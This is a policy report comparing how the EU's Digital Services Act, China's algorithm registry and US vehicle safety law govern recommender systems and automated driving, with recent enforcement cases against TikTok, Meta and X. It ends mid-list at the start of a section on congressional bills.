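The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It calls them very large online platforms and very large online search engines. The European Commission decides which services to designate using the user numbers that companies publish. It designated the first 19 on 25 April 2023 (Lacourt 2023, *DSA*). A service must comply four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation.

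The European Commission's register of these services, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists YouTube with 416.6 million monthly users, Facebook and Instagram with 259 million each, TikTok with 135.9 million and X with 115.1 million. Roblox, a games platform, joined the list in August with 46.6 million. Stripchat, an adult site, left it in 2025 after its audience fell below the threshold.

A threshold based on audience size avoids most of the accounting problems of one based on training compute. Regulators don't have to decide when to start counting compute for a continuously retrained model, or whether a small model's total includes the compute used to train the large model it learned from. Meta's advertising model GEM and the hundreds of small models that learn from it are all part of the same two services, Facebook and Instagram.

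Users are not always easy to count. Zalando, an online fashion shop, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its whole shop and 26.8 million for goods from other sellers, the part the DSA regulates. Zalando challenged its designation, and the EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025.

Regulators also can't use audience size as an advance warning, the way they can use training compute, because a platform already has 45 million users when the heavier duties begin. A platform with 44 million users avoids those duties even if its ranker took 10^26 operations to train.

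The Commission added ChatGPT to the list on 31 August 2026, designating it as a search engine with 159.1 million users. OpenAI will therefore soon have DSA duties for the service as well as AI Act duties for the models behind it.

### What a platform must do about its recommender

The DSA defines a recommender system as any automated or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or decide its order. The definition covers both an automated list of the week's most popular videos and a transformer with billions of parameters used to rank videos.

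Article 27 applies to all online platforms except small companies. They must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender, including at least the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also tell users how to change these parameters, if the service allows it. Platforms don't have to publish numerical weights, so a user may learn that viewing history is one of the most important criteria without learning its exact weight.

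The other duties below apply only to the very large services. Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The version without it could be a feed of posts in date order or a list of what is popular in the user's country. The service can still make the personalised feed the default.

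Article 34 requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Systemic risk has a different meaning here from the one in the AI Act. It covers four groups of harm:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression;
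- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, to minors, and to people's physical and mental well-being.

Companies must assess these risks every year, and also before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. They must consider how the design of their recommenders affects each risk (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Article 34 separately lists the systems that select and present advertisements, so the assessment must cover GEM even if an advertisement isn't a recommendation in the ordinary sense.

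Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as testing and changing the recommender. The company chooses which measures to take, and the Commission can later decide that its choice was inadequate.

Article 37 requires platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. According to the law firm Freshfields, auditors assess whether a platform's measures against the risks are adequate and how transparent its algorithmic processes are. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

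Article 40 of the DSA lets the Commission and the national regulator ask a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Researchers can apply to the national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks as the DSA defines them, although a platform can object if the data would expose trade secrets. The companies that run most of the largest feeds, including YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles a large share of these requests.

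The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, twice the maximum in the AI Act for providers of general-purpose models. Six per cent of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue alone would be about $11.8 billion.

These duties don't depend on training compute. The Commission could ask TikTok how many operations it took to train its ranker, but the answer wouldn't change TikTok's duties. The DSA also doesn't require the kind of model evaluation that the AI Act does, in which a developer tests what its model can do, such as whether it can help somebody make a weapon. The tests in Article 35 concern a recommender's effects on the service's users.

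### A yearly cycle at TikTok

TikTok was among the first services on the list, so its first risk assessment was due in the summer of 2023. Platforms publish an assessment only after the audit that follows it, so the first reports appeared in November 2024, more than a year after the companies wrote them. Platforms can remove confidential parts before publishing.

The Commission doesn't have to rely on the published versions or the auditor's opinion. After opening proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, it examined the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its requests for information, along with published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the preliminary view it reached on 6 February 2026 about infinite scroll, autoplay,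 push notifications and the personalised recommender.

According to the Commission, TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use in its assessment, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok's main safeguards were screen-time tools and parental controls, but the Commission thought that users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily and that the parental controls took time and skill to set up.

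A second preliminary finding, on 6 November 2026, dealt more directly with the recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok had measures to vary the feed and a "not interested" button. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the measures didn't reduce repetition enough and that the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices.

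A made-up formula shows how this could happen:

score = 10 × chance of a like + expected seconds watched − 20 × chance of pressing "not interested"

Suppose a user often presses "not interested" on weight-loss videos but tends to watch them to the end.

| Video | Chance of a like | Expected seconds watched | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
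| Weight loss | 2% | 30 | 30% | 24.2 | −5.8 |
| Cooking | 10% | 15 | 2% | 15.6 | 0.6 |

The weight-loss video ranks first only when the formula includes viewing time. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on users' stated preferences, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Without viewing time, TikTok would lose a good deal of information, because many people watch videos without pressing a button. The changes would also intervene more in the design of a recommender than anything in frontier AI law does.

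The Commission's two notices concern the signals that TikTok's feed uses, the videos it shows and the controls around it, and neither mentions the size of TikTok's model.

TikTok rejects both findings. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the February one "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November, the company said that the Commission had distorted "our platform's architecture" and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

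### Enforcement against X and Meta

A preliminary finding is more like a charge than a verdict. The company can read the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can then issue a final decision, with or without a fine, or close the case. Before that, it can also accept commitments from the company and make them legally binding.

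The table lists the main steps since December 2025 in the cases against the three companies, including some that don't concern recommenders.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Deceptive design, advertising transparency, researchers' access to data | Final decision, €120 million fine |
| 26 January 2026 | X | Recommenders, including the change to a Grok-based one; separately, the Grok chatbot | Investigation, no finding |
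| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design, including the recommenders | Preliminary finding |
| 15 July 2026 | X | Plan to correct breaches | Commission accepted the plan |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Rabbit holes in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments |
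| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

**X.** The Commission's case against X began on 18 December 2023 and has covered recommender risks from the start, according to IT-Online. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep documents about its algorithms and asked for access to some of its technical interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches. One of these, poor data access for researchers, makes it harder for outsiders to study the feed.

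On 26 January 2026, six days after X published the code for Phoenix, the Commission extended its investigation into X's recommenders. EUbusiness reports that the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and mitigated all systemic risks, as defined in the DSA, from its recommenders, including the effect of switching to a Grok-based one. Phoenix isn't a general model, but this doesn't matter under the DSA because the question is whether the change affected the service's risks.

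The Commission opened a separate case about the Grok chatbot on the same day. X users had been able to ask Grok to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexual images. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said it would examine whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform.

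On 15 July, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its breaches (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). But as of 6 November 2026, nearly three years after the case began, the Commission's register showed no finding on X's recommender.

The European Commission's July finding against Meta, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), names the same four features as the one against TikTok. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, Meta hadn't taken account of information about how long minors use its apps at night, or of how optimising formats such as Reels could lead to excessive use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommenders focus less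 on engagement.

Meta's binding commitments concern how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will also let people explain their appeals and attach evidence. An investigation into the visibility of political content continues and could bear on how Meta ranks posts.

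The December finding concerns advertising, the business that GEM serves. Millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram received billions of views in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Some used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly become rich from an investment. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) lists the faults as weak detection of fake accounts, poor tools for reporting scams and too little study of the scammers' methods. Neither account mentions the models that decide who sees each advertisement. This omission seems important because a ranker that is good at finding people likely to click could also be good at finding people likely to fall for a scam.

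### Do the risk assessments work?

Platforms write their own risk assessments, which gives them some freedom over what to leave out. The Commission thinks TikTok left out night-time use by minors, for example. The Grok scandal raises similar doubts. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that users made at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images with the chatbot and spread them on X. She argues that the DSA's risk framework should have helped to prevent this, and calls the Commission's investigation a "critical stress test" for the law. She also asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules.

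A company can also name a risk without reducing it. Meta named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments for Facebook and Instagram, and the risk stayed largely the same, Help Net Security reports. The Commission thinks the evidence suggests that Meta did not learn from this. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied "We flat out reject this" and said the company had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. By that count, users reported nearly 13 million before Meta removed them. The 159 million also excludes scams that stayed up.

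Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees the TikTok case as a sign of wider difficulties in enforcing the duty to assess risks, and expects the case to matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Enforcement is difficult partly because Article 34 requires a diligent assessment but sets no measure of compulsive use, no test for a rabbit hole and no level of acceptable harm. Legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog were already calling for a clearer standard for assessing recommenders in 2023.

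The same vagueness can also work against the companies. No article of the DSA bans infinite scroll, so the Commission has to derive its demands from the general duties in Articles 34 and 35. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta contestable and sees the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. TikTok and Meta dispute findings against them, so a court may eventually have to settle the legal question.

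Enforcement is also slow. The first preliminary finding on TikTok's recommender came two years after the case opened, and Meta's took almost 26 months. By 3 December 2026 the Commission had made preliminary findings in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to *Soziale Medien*, a report in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen. The three were X and the online shops Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). The Commission has yet to fine a social network over its feed. It replies to critics that its decisions must survive in court and that it aims to improve services rather than hand out fines. Meta's commitments are some evidence of that aim, but they improved a reporting form, and changing a recommender would probably cost Meta far more.

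### How the AI Act deals with platforms

A general-purpose model inside a very large platform could be subject to both the DSA and the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, such a model is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, and the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

Suppose a video platform builds its recommender from its own language model, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The AI Act would normally require the company to evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. Under Recital 118, the company could argue that its yearly DSA assessment means it is presumed to meet these duties. If tests showed that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, the presumption would probably fail. But the company might never run those tests, because doing so could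 cost it the presumption.

This argument has limits. The presumption applies only to the extent that the model is part of the platform, so OpenAI could not use ChatGPT's designation to cover a model that it also sells to other companies. The presumption covers only "corresponding" duties, and the DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's copyright policy or public summary of training data. It also appears only in a recital of the AI Act, not in its articles.

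In January 2026, the Commission used the DSA to investigate Grok, a general model inside a very large platform. It could not fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until about six months later.

The AI Act nearly covered recommenders more directly. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that listed the recommenders of very large social media platforms as high-risk AI systems. Their providers would have had to meet rules on training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The DSA has few such rules about how a company builds and runs a system. Negotiators dropped the entry from the final Act, probably because the DSA already covered the same platforms. The final list does include AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but this doesn't cover a feed designed to hold attention, even if the feed affects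 how people vote.

Parliament's entry would still have left out some of the largest recommenders, because it covered only systems that recommend user content on social media, such as TikTok's "For You" feed and X's Phoenix. It would not have covered GEM, which selects advertisements, or the models that online shops use to rank their products.

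## China's recommendation rules and algorithm registry

China regulates recommenders that choose advertisements or rank products in online shops, which the European Parliament's dropped entry would not have covered. Its Provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, have no compute threshold or minimum audience. They apply based on what a company's algorithm does, and the company must also register the algorithm if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people.

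The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads enforcement. The telecommunications ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator share the work.

### The five classes of algorithm

Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina's English translation, 2022) names five classes of algorithm that companies use to provide information to users. Most of the examples below come from the CAC's first public list of registered algorithms, which Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* sorted by company in 2022.

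| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Generating or synthesising content | Visual effects in the video app Kuaishou |
| Personalised recommendation | The feed of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese sister app to TikTok |
| Ranking and selection | Lists of trending topics |
| Search and filtering | Search on the video site Youku |
| Dispatching and decision-making | Meituan's system for assigning and routing food deliveries |

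Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to register. The Provisions don't define either phrase. A 2018 rule on security assessments gives forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming as examples, along with any other service that gives the public a channel to speak or can mobilise people to act. In practice, registration covers a wider range of services. The first list included a stock-trading app, two recruiting apps and an app for sharing baby pictures within a family.

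Article 23 requires regulators to grade services by their power over opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of data and degree of interference in users' behaviour. Training compute is not one of the criteria. If the 2 × 10^26 FLOP ad ranker served a Chinese short-video app, its owner would probably have to register it.

China's recommendation rules cover algorithms that provide information to users, while a driving policy sends commands to a car. This is a simpler explanation for why XPeng, NIO and Baidu's driving systems were missing from the first list than Interconnected's guess that the technology was too experimental or too strategically valuable. A robotaxi company might have to register the algorithm that assigns cars to passengers but not the one that drives them. China controls the driving itself through permits, which the authorities suspended after an incident in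 Wuhan.

### Duties to users and to the state

Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. This ban is more direct than the general risk duties behind the European Commission's case against TikTok. But the Provisions don't specify how much use counts as addiction, so a regulator still has to decide.

Under Article 17, a provider must offer either recommendations that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If the user switches it off, the provider must stop at once. Users can also choose or delete the tags that the platform uses to target them. All providers must offer this choice, whereas the EU requires it only of very large ones.

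Other articles protect particular groups:

- Providers may not push content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour, and may not use recommendations to get them addicted to the internet. They must develop versions suited to minors. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of China's AI rules, describe these as modes that limit both content and time.
- Services for older people must take account of needs such as travel and medical care, and must watch for online fraud.
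- Companies that dispatch workers, such as delivery riders, must protect their pay and rest. This covers the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay and set working time.
- Shops may not use a customer's habits or preferences to set unreasonably different prices.

The Provisions also have a political purpose. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations". Article 11 requires them to actively show content that fits these orientations on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows, even though Article 14 forbids them to manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion. Providers also need a permit to offer news, and may not spread news from organisations outside a state-approved range.

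Regulators can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. A fine that size would be negligible for ByteDance. Regulators can also order a service to suspend updates temporarily, which would quickly lose users for a news or video feed. These penalties cover the rules on addiction, the option to turn off recommendations and registration, among others. For breaches of the duties on minors, older people, workers and prices, regulators have to rely on other laws.

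### How a company files

A provider must file within 10 working days after its service starts. The national or provincial regulator then has 30 working days to grant the filing if the documents are complete, or to refuse it and explain why. A new feed could therefore run for eight weeks before it has a filing number, so the registry can't serve as an advance warning.

Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local government guide to filing, describes a procedure in two stages. The company first registers itself, and after the regulator approves that, it files the algorithm and the product that uses it. It submits four documents:

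1. a signed commitment;
2. an account of how it fulfils its responsibility for algorithm security, which under Article 7 includes systems for checking algorithms, reviewing ethics, protecting data and responding to incidents;
3. a self-assessment report on the algorithm's security;
4. the text that it proposes to make public.

Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes screen by screen through the CAC's 2022 manual for the filing website. On the form, companies report their monthly active users, the algorithm's version number and launch date, and whether its inputs include biometric or identity information. They have 200 characters to describe the algorithm. The screens in the manual have no field for training compute.

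*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the manual as requiring companies to name each training dataset and its source, but Pekingnology reads that part of the form as optional. If Pekingnology is right, the CAC may know much less about how companies train these models than the form suggests.

The self-assessment is probably the most informative document, but the CAC doesn't publish it. Sheehan and Du think it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. They suspect it deals partly with control over public expression, because some companies registered algorithms that find and remove illegal content. The form also has sections on the algorithm's strategy and on risk prevention, which the manual doesn't show.

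Article 27 also requires these providers to carry out a security assessment under other state rules. Regulators can do their own assessment and set a deadline for fixing any problems. Providers must keep network records and give regulators technical help and data.

A company must report a change to its filed information within 10 working days. It's unclear how this applies to a model that trains continuously, as Meta's GEM does, because the weights could change every hour while the 200-character description in its filing stayed accurate for years.

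### What the public can see

According to the public entry for Douyin's feed, which Pekingnology translated, Douyin collects information about a user's device, location and behaviour, such as clicks, searches, downloads and purchases. The algorithm uses this information to pick videos from a pool of candidates.

Douyin gives a little more detail in the next field, the operating mechanism. A deep-learning model estimates how likely the user is to interact with each video, using past clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes. Douyin then sorts the videos, spreads similar ones apart and applies "intervention", which it doesn't explain. It uses the results to update the user's profile and the model.

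Douyin also describes an "interest exploration" mechanism to counter what Chinese regulators call information cocoons, which are similar to what the European Commission calls rabbit holes. Each set of recommendations includes some videos from categories the user has rarely watched, plus one piece of random content. Douyin gives no figure for the share of unfamiliar videos.

The other fields are the algorithm's name and class, its filing number, where the company uses it and why. iQiyi's *爱奇艺算法备案情况公示* (2024), the video site's own copy of its registry entries, gives the recommender's purpose as suggesting more relevant content and improving the user's experience. The model predicts clicks, and "manual rules" and several rounds of filtering adjust the results. Most of this description would also fit Douyin's entry. Youku's *优酷算法推荐服务公示* has the same fields and mentions that its recommender also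 selects commercial messages.

Weibo, a platform similar to X, went as far as publishing a formula for its trending list:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

Sheehan and Du point out that anyone could have guessed this. A reader who doesn't know how Weibo measures each of the four quantities still can't work out why one topic ranks above another.

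### Recommendation filings and generative-AI filings

The CAC's first list in August 2022 had 30 algorithms. The CAC has since published more lists, but no running total for recommendation algorithms seems to be public. The figures often cited in the press are for generative-AI services, which go through a different and much stricter process.

| Type of filing | Timing | What the authorities check | Latest count |
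|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | Within 10 working days after launch | Documents | 30 in the first list (August 2022); no current total |
| "Deep synthesis", meaning generated text, images, audio or video | As above | Documents | 19 batches by 30 October 2026; no total |
| Generative-AI service for the public | Before launch | Documents and the model itself | 748 by the end of 2025 |

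Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* tracks the batches in the second row. The last figure is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which reports that 446 of the 748 services completed their filing in 2025. Local regulators had also registered 435 applications that call a model already on the list, using a lighter procedure.

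For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through both processes in 2024. They described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality. For generative AI, officials use test accounts to try the model before release, and the developer may have to retrain it several times before they are satisfied. Chinese rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and Bit Wise's sources expected the tests to focus on the content of the model's answers.

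Scholars disagree about whether the generative-AI process amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang stresses that many companies now only have to register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view. There is much less room for dispute over recommenders, because the service is already running when its owner files.

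A recommender built from a language model could need both an algorithm filing and a generative-AI filing. Kuaishou would have to file the algorithm behind its feed whatever its design. If it also let the public type requests to a model like OpenOneRec and receive written answers, it would probably need the generative-AI filing too. China can apply both sets of rules without deciding whether the model is general, because the rules depend on what the service does, which is easier to observe than the breadth of a model's abilities.

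### Enforcement since November 2024

From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and the three other agencies ran a campaign against common algorithm problems on online platforms. They targeted repetitive or addictive feeds, manipulated trending lists, price discrimination against regular customers, and delivery times so short that riders had to break traffic rules.

On 30 March 2025 Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, announced a website explaining the principles of the platform's recommendation algorithm and how it predicts what users will do. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) linked the launch to government pressure on platforms. Publishing an explanation is a much smaller step than changing the feed, though it goes further than the registry entry required.

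In November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry body, issued a standard on how platforms should manage their recommendation algorithms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025). It took effect on 24 December. Group standards like this one are voluntary in China unless a law or contract makes them binding.

In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for platforms to avoid in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. It held a meeting on 3 February to put the list into effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms*.

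By May, Meituan, JD.com, Didi and other companies had made 63 changes, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Several promised not to use a worker's gender, age or record of accepting orders to allocate work. They allowed more flexible delivery times and largely ended fines for lateness. They also promised not to charge customers different prices for the same purchase based on their browsing history or willingness to pay.

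These figures come from the CAC and a state news agency, and a count of changes doesn't show how much riders or customers gained. The CAC admitted that some platforms had corrected only selected problems and that others were reluctant to act until their competitors did. A delivery company that gives its riders ten more minutes may lose orders to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds every company at once removes that disadvantage if the regulator enforces it evenly. Xinhua reported a threat of penalties for serious violations but no fines.

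### What the registry achieves

Sheehan and Du's main argument for the registry is that it gave officials a basic picture of the country's influential algorithms. Before it existed, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The CAC can now use a list of systems and the companies behind them to see where its information is poor and demand more. Western frontier AI laws provide nothing similar for recommenders.

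The registry gives the state less access than many people assumed in 2022. Interconnected wrote that the CAC had gained access to the algorithms themselves, and effectively to TikTok's, since ByteDance shares technology between its apps. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over code. They also cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to CAC officials. If that is typical, even a much longer form wouldn't help officials understand the systems much better.

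The public gets even less information. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe an AI model's uses and limits. Model cards often include test results for different groups of people, so outsiders can look for bias. China's public entries have no test results, and the government alone decides what counts as a risk. The final Provisions also dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" but kept the separate rule on unfair prices.

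A registry of deployed recommenders would be useful to a regulator in a democracy too, but the CAC also uses its powers to decide which opinions people see. The same information about a feed can help an official reduce compulsive use or suppress a protest. A country that copied the system could easily leave the duty to favour "mainstream" content out of the written rules. It would be harder to stop its government from privately pressuring companies whose algorithms it had come to understand.

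Some Chinese scholars doubt that filing is the best way to supervise a recommender. In *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, a paper on governing algorithms without opening the "black box", 张, 闫 and 张 (2024) ran experiments that recorded what platforms recommended from a user's point of view. They could measure differences between the results, and they propose that regulators test platforms this way on a large scale. Such tests would work even if a company's filing were vague or its model changed every day. They would also let a regulator check whether Douyin really mixes in unfamiliar videos, but not which signals or manual rules produced the mix.

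## Vehicle safety law for automated driving

Vehicle regulators have long tested products from the outside, as some Chinese researchers now propose to do with recommenders. A safety agency can crash a car into a barrier or measure its stopping distance without reading any of its software. This works well for brakes and seat belts but is harder for a driving policy, because the regulator has to judge the car's decisions, and a car on public roads meets far more situations than anyone can stage on a test track.

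### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, a system called **self-certification**. No official approves the design before sale. The regulator buys and tests some cars, investigates complaints and crashes, and can order a recall if it finds a defect.

The EU, the UK and Japan use **type approval**. A technical service, usually an independent testing company, tests a sample vehicle and checks the manufacturer's documents. A national authority then approves the design, or "type", and the manufacturer can sell every car that matches it.

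Self-certification is faster than type approval because a company can release new driving software as soon as it thinks the software is ready. The regulator may first learn of a problem from a crash. Type approval requires an outside check before the first sale, but it covers a fixed design, and driving software can change every few weeks. Both systems allow recalls.

The US Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy for automated vehicles includes work on international standards to win acceptance abroad for US self-certification, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

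### The US federal standards

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Each standard covers a part of the car, such as brakes or lamps, or its performance in a crash, such as how well it protects occupants. By law the standards must be objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car get the same result. None includes a test of whether a car can drive itself, so a company can fit an automated driving system (ADS) to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without asking NHTSA for permission.

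Cars without manual controls have more difficulty complying, because many of the standards assume a human driver. The brake standard, for example, refers to a pedal that the driver presses. A manufacturer whose vehicle can't comply may apply for an exemption, usually by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. In July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). This was the first exemption for the commercial use of robotaxis built without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA also changed its rules so that vehicles built before an exemption takes effect can still qualify.

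NHTSA reviews automated vehicles before they carry the public mainly through exemptions, and missing pedals trigger the review. Zoox wouldn't need an exemption if it put the same driving model into a car with a steering wheel.

**Crash reports.** Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. Companies must report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the amended order as the current version.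 The department's September strategy leaves crash reporting in force.

The order's crash reports are of limited use for judging a model. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drove, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. They must give the software version involved but can mark it as confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether crashes became more common after a particular release.

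**Recalls.** A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA has treated software as vehicle equipment since at least 2016, so faulty code can be a defect even if the car's hardware works. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it fixed most of them with an over-the-air update. Waymo has also recalled its driving software several times.

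Defects are harder to define when the software works as its designers intended but handles an unusual scene badly. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that has not failed but isn't good enough for the situation. It named no company and set no standard. It told developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of the month, and warned that it could use its enforcement powers against those that did nothing.

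Police and state agencies enforce state traffic law, and the department expects that a violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect that NHTSA can pursue.

### Federal rules and bills in December 2026

NHTSA is rewriting many of its standards to suit vehicles without drivers, but it has done much less to specify how well a vehicle must drive.

| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
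| Brake pedals in vehicles that only an ADS can drive | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Lamps, turn-signal controls and optional marker lights for automated vehicles | Proposed in October 2026; comments closed in late November |
| Other standards, including displays, windscreen wiping, rear visibility and occupant protection | Revisions proposed or in progress |
| Voluntary guidance on remote operation, over-the-air updates and emergency workers | In preparation, to replace guidance from 2017 |
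| Minimum driving performance for an ADS | NHTSA preparing a first request for public comment |

Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports only a proposal to remove the brake pedal requirement, although the headline of Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) suggests that the requirement has already gone. The lighting proposal would standardise cyan marker lamps for manufacturers that choose to fit them, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that one member of the public warned NHTSA that drivers who recognise a cautious automated car may cut in front of it.

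The planned performance standard matters far more for driving policies. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. According to the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA expects to identify the driving skills an ADS needs, check them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and choose measures for predicting and tracking safety. A three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, will support the work. After the request for comment, NHTSA would still have to publish a proposal, take comments and write a final rule, which usually takes years.

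Congress has passed no law on automated driving this year, although several bills made progress:

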